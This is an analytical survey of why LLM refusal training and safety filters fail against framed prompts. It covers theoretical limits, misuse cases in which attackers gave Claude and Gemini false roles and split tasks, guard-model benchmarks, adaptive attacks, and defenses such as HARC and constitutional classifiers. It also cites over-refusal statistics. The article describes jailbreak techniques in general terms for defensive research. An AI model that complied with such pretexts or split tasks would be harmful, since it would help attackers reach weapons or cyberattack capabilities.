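*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) gives three arguments that some of these limits hold in principle for filters that allow or block text according to its meaning.

The first concerns computer programs, which models can read and write. Rice's theorem (1953) applies to any property of what a program does that some programs have and others lack. It states that no procedure can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether it has the property. "Behaves harmfully" is such a property, so no filter can identify every harmful program without also flagging some harmless ones.

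The theorem assumes computers with unlimited memory so, as Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't strictly apply to real computers or to text of limited length. Still, virus detection shows that the problem is hard in practice too. The theorem also doesn't rule out a filter that classifies most programs correctly, or one that over-refuses by blocking any program it can't analyze.

Their second argument is about codes. If a filter should block the cake recipe, it should also block an encoded copy that the user can decode, because the user learns the same thing. But there is some code in which a harmless weather report stands for the recipe, and the filter has no information about which codes the user has. To be certain of blocking the recipe, it would have to block the report too. The same reasoning applies to every other text, so a filter that follows this rule must block everything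 or allow everything.

This proof assumes that the model can apply any code the user describes and that the filter checks only the model's answer. Glukhov and colleagues accept that the proof wouldn't cover a filter that also checks the prompt, where it might find the instructions for the code. They also leave out defenses that examine the model's activations. Such a defense might detect the harm before the model encodes its answer.

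The third argument, which the paper calls mosaic prompting, is the most relevant to everyday use. A person can divide a harmful project into parts, ask for each part in a separate conversation and combine the answers. For the plum cake, the parts might be a way to soak fruit, a basic batter and a baking time for a heavy cake. Each answer appears in ordinary cookbooks, and a filter that checks one conversation at a time has no basis for blocking any of them.

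But the user must know which parts to request and how they fit together. Someone who doesn't know what makes the family's cake special may end up with an ordinary one. In the extreme case, a user could assemble any forbidden text from single letters, but only if they already knew the text. Mosaic prompting is therefore most useful to people who know enough to plan a project but lack the time or skill to do all the work.

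These arguments rule out a guarantee that a filter will always work, but they don't establish how often it will fail. Glukhov and colleagues conclude that developers should treat misuse as a security problem, using measures such as access controls and monitoring as well as better classifiers.

### False roles in real attacks

Real attackers have used both false roles and divided tasks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude to target about 30 organizations, including technology companies and government agencies, and a handful of the intrusions succeeded.

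The operators told Claude that they worked for legitimate cybersecurity firms and were testing defenses. Their software also split the attack into small technical tasks that looked legitimate on their own. According to Anthropic, Claude carried out 80% to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. Anthropic eventually noticed the attack because the activity was sustained, which no single message would have shown.

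This account doesn't include a test of the same requests without the false role. A case in Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) comes closer to one. An attacker linked to China asked Google's Gemini to find weaknesses in a system the attacker had already broken into, and Gemini declined to give details. The attacker then claimed to be competing in a capture-the-flag event, in which people practice hacking on systems set up for the purpose, and Gemini gave useful help. The attacker later used the same pretext for other tasks.

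Google Threat Intelligence Group points out that the questions would have been benign if the user had really been taking part in a competition. Google later strengthened Gemini and its classifiers against such requests. If the changes work by making Gemini more suspicious of users who say they are in a competition, those telling the truth may now get more refusals.

In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* described a hacking group that used similar tactics, giving Gemini the role of a security expert and inventing a research project to go with it. Such a prompt both assigns the model a role and misstates the user's purpose, so its success could support either the second explanation or the fifth.

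Other attackers divided up their work. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Bans Accounts Tied To China, Russia, North Korea* recounts a case from OpenAI's October 2025 threat report in which Russian-speaking operators asked for malware code step by step after ChatGPT blocked their direct requests. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes four weapons projects whose developers spread their work over many sessions. One developer, whom Anthropic links to a Chinese defense manufacturer, claimed to work for an equipment maker in the US defense sector. Separately, a Russian buyer used Claude to obtain restricted goods through requests for quotes and supplier searches, each of which looked routine.

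These cases show that attackers use false roles and that the roles sometimes work. They can't show how often, because companies publish only the cases they detect and consider important. The published cases also don't include a count of the honest security testers who sent similar requests, which we would need for a calculation like the one above.

### Research with both medical and military uses

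The same Anthropic report includes five cases in biology where even a full investigation left the users' intentions uncertain. The users were working scientists, and Anthropic doesn't claim they meant any harm. Some were studying how viruses cause disease or escape the immune system, research that could help people develop vaccines or make a virus more dangerous. Others were redesigning toxins, mostly with medical aims.

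Anthropic's biological classifier blocked some of the virus work but little of the toxin work. The company had designed it mainly to stop novices from getting help with known biological weapons, and the toxin projects involved new compounds. Anthropic concludes that in such technical areas "a classifier cannot simultaneously enable benefit and prevent harm" because it can't reliably identify the user's intent.

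Users may not know the purpose of their own work, either. Anthropic cites the Soviet Biopreparat program, which employed thousands of researchers to develop biological weapons, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive science. A model could have asked those researchers about their intentions, received honest answers and still helped the weapons program.

Anthropic often became suspicious because of information from outside the request, such as links to military institutes or efforts to hide where the traffic came from. Even that was weak evidence of danger. When the company reviewed 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

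### Requests to refuse whatever the intent

The main objection to the fifth explanation is that many successful jailbreaks involve no real doubt about the right answer. A model should refuse to give instructions for a mass-casualty weapon to a novelist, a professor or anyone else it can't identify, because the possible harm is so large. If it refuses the plain request but answers the same request inside a story, it has failed to apply a rule that doesn't depend on intent.

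Many benchmark results are of this kind. In the Adversarial Humanities Benchmark, rewritten requests about such weapons succeeded slightly more often than the average across all subjects. If models answered mainly because they gave users the benefit of the doubt, they should have refused requests about weapons much more often than requests about less serious harms. The fifth explanation therefore accounts best for failures in fields such as cybersecurity and biology, where honest professionals need the same details as attackers.

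Published policies partly reflect this division. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by thezvi, summarizes the February 2025 version of OpenAI's document on how it wants its models to behave. The summary lists separate rules for sensitive and restricted content. Sensitive content, such as gore and erotica, is acceptable in some contexts. Restricted content includes hazardous information, and the exception for it covers transforming material, for example by translating it. A fictional setting can therefore justify a gory scene more easily than a set of dangerous instructions.

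The October 2025 Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) tells models to consider which actions depend on assumptions about the user's intent and to ask clarifying questions where appropriate. This advice is meant to prevent misunderstandings, and it works much less well against deception, because an attacker who lies about their profession can make up answers to those questions too.

For the most capable biological tools, Anthropic has concluded that it can't rely on what users say about themselves. It argues that the only safe way to offer these tools is through programs for trusted users, which would let it establish a scientist's role before the conversation starts.

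## Are framed prompts really the hardest case?

The claim that framed prompts are the hardest case for refusal training could mean that they have the highest attack success rate, that they are the hardest to classify correctly as harmful or harmless, or that they are the hardest to fix. The claim is strongest for classification. An attack with a high success rate isn't necessarily hard to classify or fix. If an attack succeeded every time but always contained the same strange string of characters, a simple filter could recognize it and a developer could quickly block it.

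### Telling harmful framed prompts from harmless ones

Guard models are separate models that label prompts or responses as harmful or safe. They give the most direct evidence about classification because labeling is all they do. Testers usually summarize their accuracy with the F1 score, which combines two rates. Precision is the share of flagged prompts that really are harmful, and recall is the share of harmful prompts that the guard flags. With precision P and recall R,

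F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

A guard that flags 50 of 100 harmful prompts and no harmless ones has a precision of 100% and a recall of 50%, so its F1 score is about 67%.

In 2024, framing made a large difference to these scores. *WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) tested guards on plain and framed prompts, with harmful and harmless examples of each. Meta's original Llama Guard scored 70.5% on plain prompts and 32.6% on framed ones. GPT-4, which the researchers simply asked to judge each prompt, scored 93.4% and 81.6%. Framing lowered Llama Guard's score by about 38 points and that of GPT-4, the more capable model, by about 12. The researchers' own guard, also called WildGuard, was trained partly on framed prompts and beat GPT-4 on such prompts by up to 3.9 points.

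People also found the labeling hard. Three annotators judged whether each prompt in the WildGuard test set was harmful, and their agreement was only 0.55 on the kappa scale, where 1 is perfect. That figure covers plain and framed prompts together, so it doesn't show how much of the disagreement came from framing.

Newer guards aren't always better at recognizing harmful requests. In *RealGuard* (2026), Llama Guard 4 had an average F1 score of 65.5%, slightly below Llama Guard 3's 68.8%. Those averages don't separate framed prompts from plain ones, but Lin, You and colleagues (2026) report separate results for Llama Guard 3 in *Reflect-Guard*. They also used 1,000 examples to train a version of it to write a short analysis of each prompt before giving a verdict, and evaluated both versions on the WildGuard test.

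| | Llama Guard 3 | Trained to reason first |
|---|---|---|
| F1 on plain prompts | 86.7% | 88.2% |
| F1 on framed prompts | 63.9% | 80.2% |
| Recall on plain prompts | 78.7% | 81.6% |
| Recall on framed prompts | 51.3% | 92.1% |
| Precision on framed prompts | 84.5% | 71.0% |

The gap in F1 between plain and framed prompts shrank from 23 points to 8. After the training, the guard caught a larger share of the framed harmful prompts than of the plain ones. Going by the published rates, about three quarters of the harmful prompts it still missed were plain. Many of the prompts that every version missed concerned private information or social stereotypes, such as a question about how to see who a partner is texting.

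Retraining also led to more false alarms on harmless framed prompts. Llama Guard 3 wrongly flagged about 7% of them and the retrained version about 28%, calculated from the same rates. For harmless plain prompts, the figure stayed at 2% to 3%. The training mix may have contributed to the increase, since 773 of the 1,000 examples were harmful. Framed prompts were therefore still the hardest to classify, but the main difficulty had shifted from catching the harmful ones to not flagging the harmless ones.

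### Old framings and new ones

A framed prompt's age also affects how hard it is to recognize. Lin and colleagues tested Llama Guard 3 on 282 jailbreaks from JailbreakBench. It caught 98% of those built from ready-made templates, 93% of those containing strings found by automated search, and only 75.6% of those that another model had reworded to get past refusal. The easiest and hardest prompts in this test were both readable framings. Even after the training, the guard missed five jailbreaks, four of which used elaborate fictional or educational settings.

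*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten guard models on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 written for the study. Most of the new prompts put the request in a professional setting. Qwen3Guard-8B, the best performer overall, classified 91.0% of the public prompts correctly but only 33.8% of the new ones. IBM's Granite Guardian 3.2 5B fell only from 56.2% to 49.7%, so it did much better than Qwen3Guard-8B on the new prompts.

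The raw comparison is a little unfair because the public set contained many ordinary harmless conversations and the new set almost none. Correcting for this makes little difference for Qwen3Guard. Its published totals imply that it caught about 90% of the harmful public prompts and at most 36% of the harmful new ones.

A developer whose guard trained on public jailbreaks would see such a drop, because the public score partly measures memory. Young points out that this explanation is unproven, since the new prompts also differ in style. Across the ten guards, the error rate was 96.8% for prompts with business settings, 76.6% for research settings, about 55% for public collections of jailbreaks, and 9% to 28% for the groups of mostly plain JailbreakBench prompts. Young wrote the new prompts expecting these styles to work, and only 28 of them used business settings.

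Some of the new prompts may not be harmful. One, which the paper presents as an example of a disguised attack, asks which security mechanisms protect against social engineering (tricking people into giving up information or access). Many people ask that for honest reasons, and a guard isn't obviously wrong to allow it. The annotators agreed closely on their labels, with a kappa of 0.89, but they shared the study's definition of harm, so their agreement doesn't show that the definition is right.

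### The MLCommons jailbreak benchmark

Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025) compared attack success for framed and plain requests on a large scale in *Introducing v0.5 of the Jailbreak Benchmark from MLCommons*. They sent 1,200 plain harmful prompts, covering 12 kinds of hazard, to 39 open-weight models, which they did not name. They then applied every attack tactic to every prompt, so that no tactic could look strong because it was paired with easier requests. The tactics included roleplay, misdirection and changes of language, each within a single message.

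Under attack, the share of safe responses fell from 79.89% to 60.07%, a Resilience Gap of 19.81 points after rounding. All 39 models did worse. The benchmark also converts scores into five grades, and MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* reports that 35 models received a lower grade under attack. Six of them dropped two grades.

The tactics differed widely around this average. All but one lowered at least one model's safe responses by more than 30 points, but two had a much larger overall effect than the rest and one had almost none. Maple and colleagues point out that many attacks have adjustable settings, so even the success rate for a named attack may apply to only one version of it.

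In their own October 2026 benchmark, the gap was only 7.57 points on eight systems, and three of the eight did better under attack. The result for the 39 earlier models therefore does not hold for all systems.

### Disguised words and respectable purposes

Framings also differ greatly from one another. In *Stop Testing Attacks, Start Diagnosing Defenses*, Dhahbi and Thimmaraju (2026) sorted 13 techniques by which of four defensive checks each was meant to get past: the wording of the request, its purpose, the wording of the answer, or what the answer would enable someone to do. They applied the techniques to 81 harmful prompts and sent the modified prompts to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which have each since had several successors.

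A model judge scored each response from 0 (full refusal) to 3 (full answer). In the table, the first figure is the share of full answers. The second is a weighted rate that counts a full answer as one success, a response with most of the requested information as two thirds, and a partial leak as one third.

| What the prompt changes | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (plain request) | 2% / 7% | 2% / 7% | 11% / 21% |
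| The wording of the request | 3% / 10% | 3% / 8% | 12% / 22% |
| The apparent purpose | 7% / 62% | 3% / 45% | 33% / 72% |
| The form of the answer | 61% / 87% | 24% / 51% | 34% / 78% |
| The question itself | 47% / 82% | 39% / 80% | 33% / 78% |

Swapping letters for lookalike symbols, or splitting the request into pieces, worked slightly less well than asking plainly on all three models. Gemini's weighted rate fell from 21.4% to 14.8% with swapped letters. Some responses mentioned the trick before refusing, so the disguise seems to have made the models more likely to refuse. Of the disguises, only replacing harmful terms with euphemisms helped. Presenting the request as fiction or giving it a respectable purpose worked far better, so "framed prompts" include some of the least and some of the most effective attacks in this test.

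Dhahbi and Thimmaraju conclude that the checks on answers are the weakest. Their experiment doesn't isolate those checks, because the prompts in the last two rows also gave the request a respectable purpose. The judge was also given the category of harm but not the original request. When a prompt replaces a question about committing a crime with one about detecting it, an informative answer may be harmless, and the judge can't check whether it would help a criminal without seeing the original request. The researchers call the four checkpoints a useful abstraction, since they had no access to the models' internals.

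### What counts as a successful answer

The attack success rate across this whole test was 22.6% counting only full answers. The weighted rate for the same responses was 52.7%. Most of the difference comes from the roughly 42% of responses that the judge rated as containing most of the requested information, all of which count as failures under the stricter measure.

*A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) reports errors in the opposite direction, where earlier evaluation methods greatly overstated how well jailbreaks worked compared with human judgments. One reason is that jailbreaks that get past a model's safety training also tend to make the model less capable, so it complies but gives a vague or wrong answer. The paper's judge first checks for a refusal, then rates how specific and convincing the answer is.

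These findings are compatible because they concern different responses. If the model plays the plum cake family's cook and talks warmly about fruit and brandy without giving any correct quantities, a lenient judge may count the attack as a success even though the user still can't bake the cake. If the model declines to share the recipe but then lists every ingredient "in general terms", a strict judge may count the attack as a failure even though the model has revealed most of the secret. Framed prompts probably produce more of both kinds of response than plain ones do, since models tend to answer vaguely within a story and partially when the request has a respectable purpose.

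*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six automatic judges with human labels on two sets of responses. The most accurate, JADES, splits each request into smaller questions and scores the answer to each. It wrongly counted 5.8% of failed jailbreaks as successes on one set and 3.9% on the other. The StrongREJECT judge came second on both. Judges that give one overall verdict did worse.

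On the second set, which contains no outright refusals, the JailbreakBench judge matched human labels on 85.5% of responses, but about a third of the responses it labeled successful were failures. It also missed some real successes, which partly offset those errors. It would therefore have reported a success rate of about 26%, fairly close to the 22% that people found, despite mislabeling many individual responses.

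The effect of such errors on a success rate is easy to calculate. If h is the true share of harmful answers, t the share of harmful answers that the judge catches, and f the share of harmless answers that it wrongly flags, then

measured rate = t × h + f × (1 − h)

With t = 90% and f = 10%, a true rate of 2% becomes a measured rate of 11.6%, while a true rate of 50% stays at 50%. Lenient judging therefore exaggerates low rates most. If a judge made the same errors on plain and framed requests, the gap between them would look smaller than it is. If it raised more false alarms on framed requests, it would exaggerate the gap.

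On a calibration set of 921 items altered with the same attack techniques, the MLCommons benchmark's judge missed 17.1% of harmful answers and wrongly flagged 29.7% of harmless ones. The measured rate of harmful answers under attack was 39.9%. If the judge had the same error rates there, the formula gives a true rate of about 19%. But the measured rate for plain requests was only 20.1%, and a judge with those error rates would flag at least 29.7% of answers even if none were harmful. The judge must therefore have wrongly flagged a smaller share of the harmless answers to plain requests.

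In the worst case, judging error could account for most or all of the 20-point gap. The uniform fall across 39 models doesn't rule this out, because one biased judge would shift all their scores in the same direction. The worst case is unlikely, since the calibration items may have been harder to judge than typical responses. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that the judge wasn't accurate enough for a finished benchmark. The roughly 51-point gap in the Adversarial Humanities Benchmark is much harder to explain as judging error.

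### Fifty tries at 2%

An attacker who fails can try again. If each try succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n tries is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For p = 2% and n = 50, this is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. A developer could truthfully report that a model resists 98% of attacks even though an attacker who makes 50 attempts gets an answer nearly two times in three.

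The calculation depends on independence, which a published rate of 2% doesn't guarantee. Very different patterns could produce the same average, as these invented cases show.

| Where the 2% comes from | 1 try | 10 tries | 50 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every request has a 2% chance on each try | 2% | 18% | 64% |
| One request in 10 has a 20% chance, and the rest have none | 2% | 9% | 10% |
| One request in 50 always succeeds, and the rest never do | 2% | 2% | 2% |

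To test consistency, Dhahbi and Thimmaraju sent each of 309 combinations of prompt, technique and model ten times. The judge gave the same level all ten times in 49% of cases, and the levels differed by at most one in 92%. They conclude that a single run is reliable enough. That is reasonable for comparing techniques, but even ten runs can't rule out a small chance of success. A request with a 2% chance of success on each try would fail all ten times in 82% of cases.

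Attackers also usually change the story, role or wording between attempts instead of sending identical text 50 times. These changes give them chances to succeed that repeating one prompt wouldn't. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) examines how the number of attempts and the way a tester combines them can change the conclusions drawn from a single benchmark.

### Conversations over several turns

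Long conversations are the most obvious other candidate for the hardest case, because the attacker can respond to each refusal. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026) compared them with single-message attacks on 15 closed models, using 2,006 single-message attacks per model and 6,986 attacks within conversations in total. Conley and Chang work for Cisco, which sells AI security products and so has a commercial interest in the subject.

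| Model | Single message | Conversation | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% | +55.25 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% | +21.94 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% | +8.97 |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% | −26.16 |
| Amazon Nova Lite | 63.61% | 28.87% | −34.74 |

Attacks spread over a conversation were much more successful than single-message attacks against some models, but less successful against all three Amazon models tested. A low success rate for single-message attacks therefore doesn't guarantee a low rate in conversation. A model's settings could matter as much as the kind of attack. Turning on reasoning in xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast cut the success rate of conversational attacks from 88.30% to 43.47%.

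However, the changes can't be attributed to adding turns, because the single-message and multi-turn tests used different attacks. Cisco's team also chose its prompts partly for their high success rates. If the single-message set happened to contain attacks that Amazon's models were especially bad at resisting, those models would seem to improve in conversation even if the extra turns made no difference. A better test would start from the same harmful requests and give both methods the same number of messages.

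Conversational attacks can also use framing. Of the five conversational strategies that Conley and Chang compared, adopting a role or persona had the highest success rate, at 29.89%, and gradual escalation had the lowest, at 20.04%. So the evidence that conversations are harder to resist is partly evidence about roleplay over several messages. The differences between models within each strategy were far larger, at about 80 to 89 percentage points.

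### Optimized strings and injected commands

Optimized strings differ more from roleplay. A program produces them by repeatedly changing a short piece of text and keeping the changes that make a harmful answer more likely. The result is often something no person would write. These strings needn't contain a character or a story, and they usually leave the request readable, although the Rome taxonomy classifies them as obfuscation.

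Optimized strings can take many queries to find. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) note that one well-known method uses 256,000 queries (500 rounds of 512) to optimize a 20-token string. They describe such methods as slow and unreliable, and say that skilled people routinely do better. In the Rome challenge, ready-made strings had the highest success rate of any label, but the model was small and the sample was too small for a firm ranking. On present evidence, optimized strings are not harder to resist than good framings, and Llama Guard 3 recognized them more often than it recognized reworded prompts.

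Injections against agents are harder to rank, because a successful one often makes the agent take an action, such as sending a file, that its safety training may never have taught it to refuse. A 90% success rate for injections and a 50% rate for jailbreaks therefore don't show that refusal training works better against jailbreaks. Injections do use both kinds of framing, although relatively few of those counted in PIAtlas used roleplay.

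### Attackers who adapt

The highest success rates come from attackers who study a particular defense and keep changing their approach. Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injections, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. They used automated search, reinforcement learning (in which a model learned to write better attacks from its earlier scores), gradient methods and human attackers, choosing whatever seemed most likely to work against each defense.

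Attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defenses. Two defenses that help an agent keep track of its user's task had let through as few as 1% of a benchmark's fixed attacks, but attacks found by search succeeded more than 95% of the time. Circuit Breakers, a defense that trains a model against jailbreaks, failed on every HarmBench request. PIGuard, the most resistant of the four filters tested, still let through 71% of the attacks. The researchers checked the successful attacks by hand, because an attack that searches for a high score can fool the automatic judge instead of the model.

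People did even better than automated search. More than 500 participants in an online competition collectively succeeded in every case on a selected set of defenses and tasks, compared with 69% for the search. A task counted as broken if anyone succeeded, so the 100% reflects many tries by hundreds of people, and no single person's success rate was that high. Nasr and colleagues also put no tight limit on computing, so their figures don't show how much it would cost to break a deployed system.

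Attackers use adaptation to find prompts, and the prompts they find are often framed. One published example of a successful jailbreak set its request in a thriller. Successful injections imitated system messages or presented the attacker's command as a necessary step in the user's task. Nasr and colleagues found no measurable difference in which types of attack succeeded between models with and without defenses that rely on special prompts.

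This makes it hard to defend the claim that framed prompts succeed more often than any other attack. A fixed framing can be weaker than a plain request, as the swapped letters were, and a well-known one can be easy to filter. Models and their defenses are worst at resisting an attacker who can keep trying, whether with roleplay, obfuscation or neither. The same experiments also suggest that the weakness is hard to fix, because three of the 12 defenses had trained models on examples of known attacks, and new attacks still got through.

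## Can training or outside filters close the gap?

Researchers disagree about how far developers can close the gap between plain and framed requests. Some expect wider or deeper safety training to be enough. Others assume any model will sometimes fail, so they put filters around it to catch the failures. Still others expect determined attackers to get through every defense, so they aim to make each success take more time and money.

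The five explanations account for part of this disagreement, because a remedy works only if it addresses the cause of the failure.

| Remedy | Cause it addresses | Likely weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal examples in many framings | Training covers too few ways of asking | A framing that nobody included |
| Training to reason about safety rules | The model's other aims outweigh refusal | Reasoning that notes the risk and continues anyway |
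| Training that ties refusal to the harm signal | The model detects harm but doesn't refuse | A disguise that leaves no harm signal |
| Training on the instruction hierarchy | The model mistakes who is speaking | A harmful request that comes openly from the user |
| Identity checks and account monitoring | The text doesn't show the user's intent | False identities and new accounts |
| Filters on requests and answers | Any of the five, if the harm is visible in the text | Text that the filter can't interpret |
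| Removing dangerous material from training data | None of the five, since it removes the knowledge itself | Knowledge that honest users also need |

### Training on more framings

Wider training had an early success in 2024, when the WildTeaming researchers fine-tuned open models on the WildJailbreak dataset. The models became better at refusing both direct and adversarial harmful requests, with little over-refusal and little loss of general ability. All four kinds of prompt in the dataset (harmful and harmless, each in direct and adversarial form) contributed to this balance.

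These gains can fade during later training, as they did in Olmo 3.1's preference training, so developers need to test models on framed prompts at every stage.

Training examples can't cover every framing an attacker might use. Nasr and colleagues broke three defenses that relied on training against known attacks, and a theorem by Wolf and colleagues implies that, under strong assumptions, making unsafe behavior rarer only lengthens the prompt an attacker needs. Training can be enough only if the model learns something from its examples that also applies to framings it has never seen.

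### Training a model to reason about its rules

OpenAI introduced one such method, deliberative alignment, in December 2024. It teaches a model the text of its safety rules and trains it to reason about them before answering. First, a model answers prompts that include the relevant rules. The developers keep the examples that apply the rules well, delete the rules from the prompts, and fine-tune the model on the result, so that it learns to recall the rules when they aren't in the prompt. They then train the model with reinforcement learning, using a judge with access to the rules to score its answers.

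A rule can cover cases missing from the training examples. If a model has learned never to reveal the plum cake recipe in any form, it can apply that rule when a request is framed as a puppet show or a crossword, even if its training included neither. Reasoning can also help the model work out what a disguised request means.

The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK government's AI Security Institute credits recent progress against biological misuse partly to added safeguards, including deliberative alignment, which trains models to apply safety rules as they reason. FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard* reports that models are generally harder to jailbreak at higher reasoning settings. But in the roleplay study by Chowdhury and colleagues, reasoning rarely led Qwen3 to refuse. Training in applying safety rules may explain the difference, but these results don't include a comparison of the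 same model with and without that training.

Anthropic has evidence that reasons can generalize better than examples. In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov and colleagues trained older Claude models in several ways and tested how they behaved in fictional dilemmas. Training on cases like those in the test improved the test scores but not the results of separate audits. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas was less similar to the test, but it nearly eliminated the model's own misbehavior on it. Training on documents explaining how and why Claude should act also helped. The study tested the model's own conduct, not its response to users' harmful requests, so it supports this approach to jailbreaks only by analogy.

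Safety training can also get worse from one model to the next. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests of an OpenAI model before its November 2026 release. With the outside biological classifiers turned off, an early version rarely refused requests in a benchmark about evading screening, unlike a comparable version of GPT-6 Astra. SecureBio reported this to OpenAI, which soon supplied an updated version that refused every request in the benchmark. Versions with the full production safeguards had refused throughout, which suggests that the filters had hidden a weakness in the model. A perfect score on one benchmark doesn't show whether the updated model would refuse the same requests in other framings.

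### Tying refusal to the harm signal

Chua and colleagues developed HARC (Harmfulness-And-Refusal Coupling) to repair the link between detecting harm and refusing. It fine-tunes the model to produce both a harmfulness signal and a refusal signal for harmful requests, and neither for harmless ones.

At selected layers, the researchers measure how closely the model's activations line up with the harmfulness direction and the refusal direction. If these cosine similarities are p₁ and p₂, the penalty for a harmful request is

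max(0, m − p₁) + max(0, m − p₂)

where m is the level that both signals should reach. Suppose m is 0.5 and a roleplay gives a harm signal of 0.6 and a refusal signal of 0.1. The first term is 0 and the second is 0.4, so training strengthens only the refusal signal. For a harmless request, the penalty is max(0, p₁) + max(0, p₂), which discourages both signals.

HARC applies similar penalties to the average activation over the first 32 tokens of the answer, so the model can still refuse when harm becomes apparent only after it starts writing. Other parts of the training teach explicit refusals and keep answers to harmless requests close to the original ones.

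The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B. The first four columns of figures are attack success rates for different framings, and the last is the share of harmless XSTest prompts the model refused. "Refusal examples" means ordinary fine-tuning on the same data as HARC, and RepBend is another method that changes activations during training.

| Training | Rewording | Persuasion | Nested fiction | Computer code | Over-refusal |
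|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 47.0% | 65.5% | 24.5% | 35.0% | 10.9% |
| Refusal examples | 4.7% | 3.7% | 9.0% | 45.5% | 23.9% |
| RepBend | 1.3% | 0.3% | 0.0% | 29.5% | 87.8% |
| HARC | 6.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 29.0% | 3.5% |

Training on ordinary refusal examples worked well against three of the four framings but more than doubled over-refusal. HARC protected the model about as well or better and reduced over-refusal on one test, though over-refusal rose slightly on a second, from 7.4% to 8.1%. Because the two methods used the same data, the difference probably comes from the coupling. On Qwen 2.5 7B, HARC lowered the average attack success rate from 63.2% to 13.3%.

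Requests hidden in computer code improved least. Chua and colleagues explain that these requests produce almost no harm signal for the training to strengthen. This supports the distinction between failing to detect harm and failing to refuse, because repairing the link between detection and refusal helped much less when detection had failed. Adding preference training lowered Llama's attack success rate for code to 6.0% but raised over-refusal. It made Qwen worse overall, with an average attack success rate of 26.0%.

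HARC hasn't been tested against attackers who know how it works and adapt to it, which is a serious omission. Circuit Breakers, a related method, did almost as well as HARC in the same Llama experiment, with an average attack success rate of 12.0% compared with 9.2%, but it failed completely against the adaptive attacks by Nasr and colleagues.

### Reading both the request and the answer

Outside filters can block a harmful request or answer even when the model doesn't refuse. An input classifier scores the user's request, and the system blocks it if the score is above a chosen threshold. Otherwise, the model starts to answer, and an output classifier updates its own score as each token appears. If that score crosses its threshold, the system stops the answer.

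Checking the output helps because the model often has to decode a disguised request to answer it. A user might ask for the plum cake recipe in a rare language or through a fable that the input classifier can't decode. If the model replies with ingredients and quantities in plain English, the output classifier can detect the recipe without decoding the request.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes how Anthropic trained filters of this kind to block information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers first wrote a "constitution", a list of permitted and restricted kinds of content. It permits explanations of high-school chemistry, for example, but not of how to purify restricted chemicals. A model without refusal training then wrote requests and answers for each category. The researchers translated and reworded these examples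 and added known jailbreak techniques.

A filter trained on examples can have gaps in coverage, just as refusal training can. But developers can change the constitution, generate new examples and retrain the filter without retraining the main model. The output classifier also learns to predict from a partial answer whether the full answer will be harmful, so it can act before the answer is finished.

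Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, one method that works across many harmful requests. They spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to get answers to ten dangerous questions. Nobody got more than six answered in detail similar to an unguarded model's, and nobody got all ten answered with at least half that detail.

The prototype refused too many harmless requests for everyday use, so the researchers built a more practical version. In automated tests, the newer version refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% without the classifiers. It increased refusals on Claude's real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%. The paid attackers tested the prototype, not the newer version, so their results don't show that the newer version would have resisted them as well.

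### One classifier for the whole exchange

An attacker who knows about the output classifier may ask for a disguised answer, which can look harmless to a classifier that reads only the answer. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with everything that came before it. If the request defines certain ordinary words as code for ingredients, the classifier has the information needed to decode the answer.

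The proof by Glukhov and colleagues about encoded answers covers only filters that see the answer alone, so it does not apply to the classifier, which reads the request.

Reading whole exchanges with a large classifier takes a lot of compute, so Cunningham and colleagues tried designs that need less. In the table, a serious failure is an attack that got answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

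| System | Attempts | Serious failures | Computing cost relative to the first system | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Small exchange classifier, then a larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

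The last system saves most of the computation by using a probe, which reads activations that the main model has already computed. On Google's Gemma 3 27B, such a probe would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate small language model. In Anthropic's system, the probe checks every exchange and sends about 5.5% of them to a larger classifier. The final score for those exchanges weights the probe's score at 0.55 and the classifier's at 0.45.

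The combination also improves accuracy, because probes and text classifiers tend to make different mistakes. A probe can use the main model's internal representation of a disguised request, while a separate classifier doesn't depend on that model's activations. If the third explanation is right and models often represent harm that they don't act on, a probe can use that information without changing the model.

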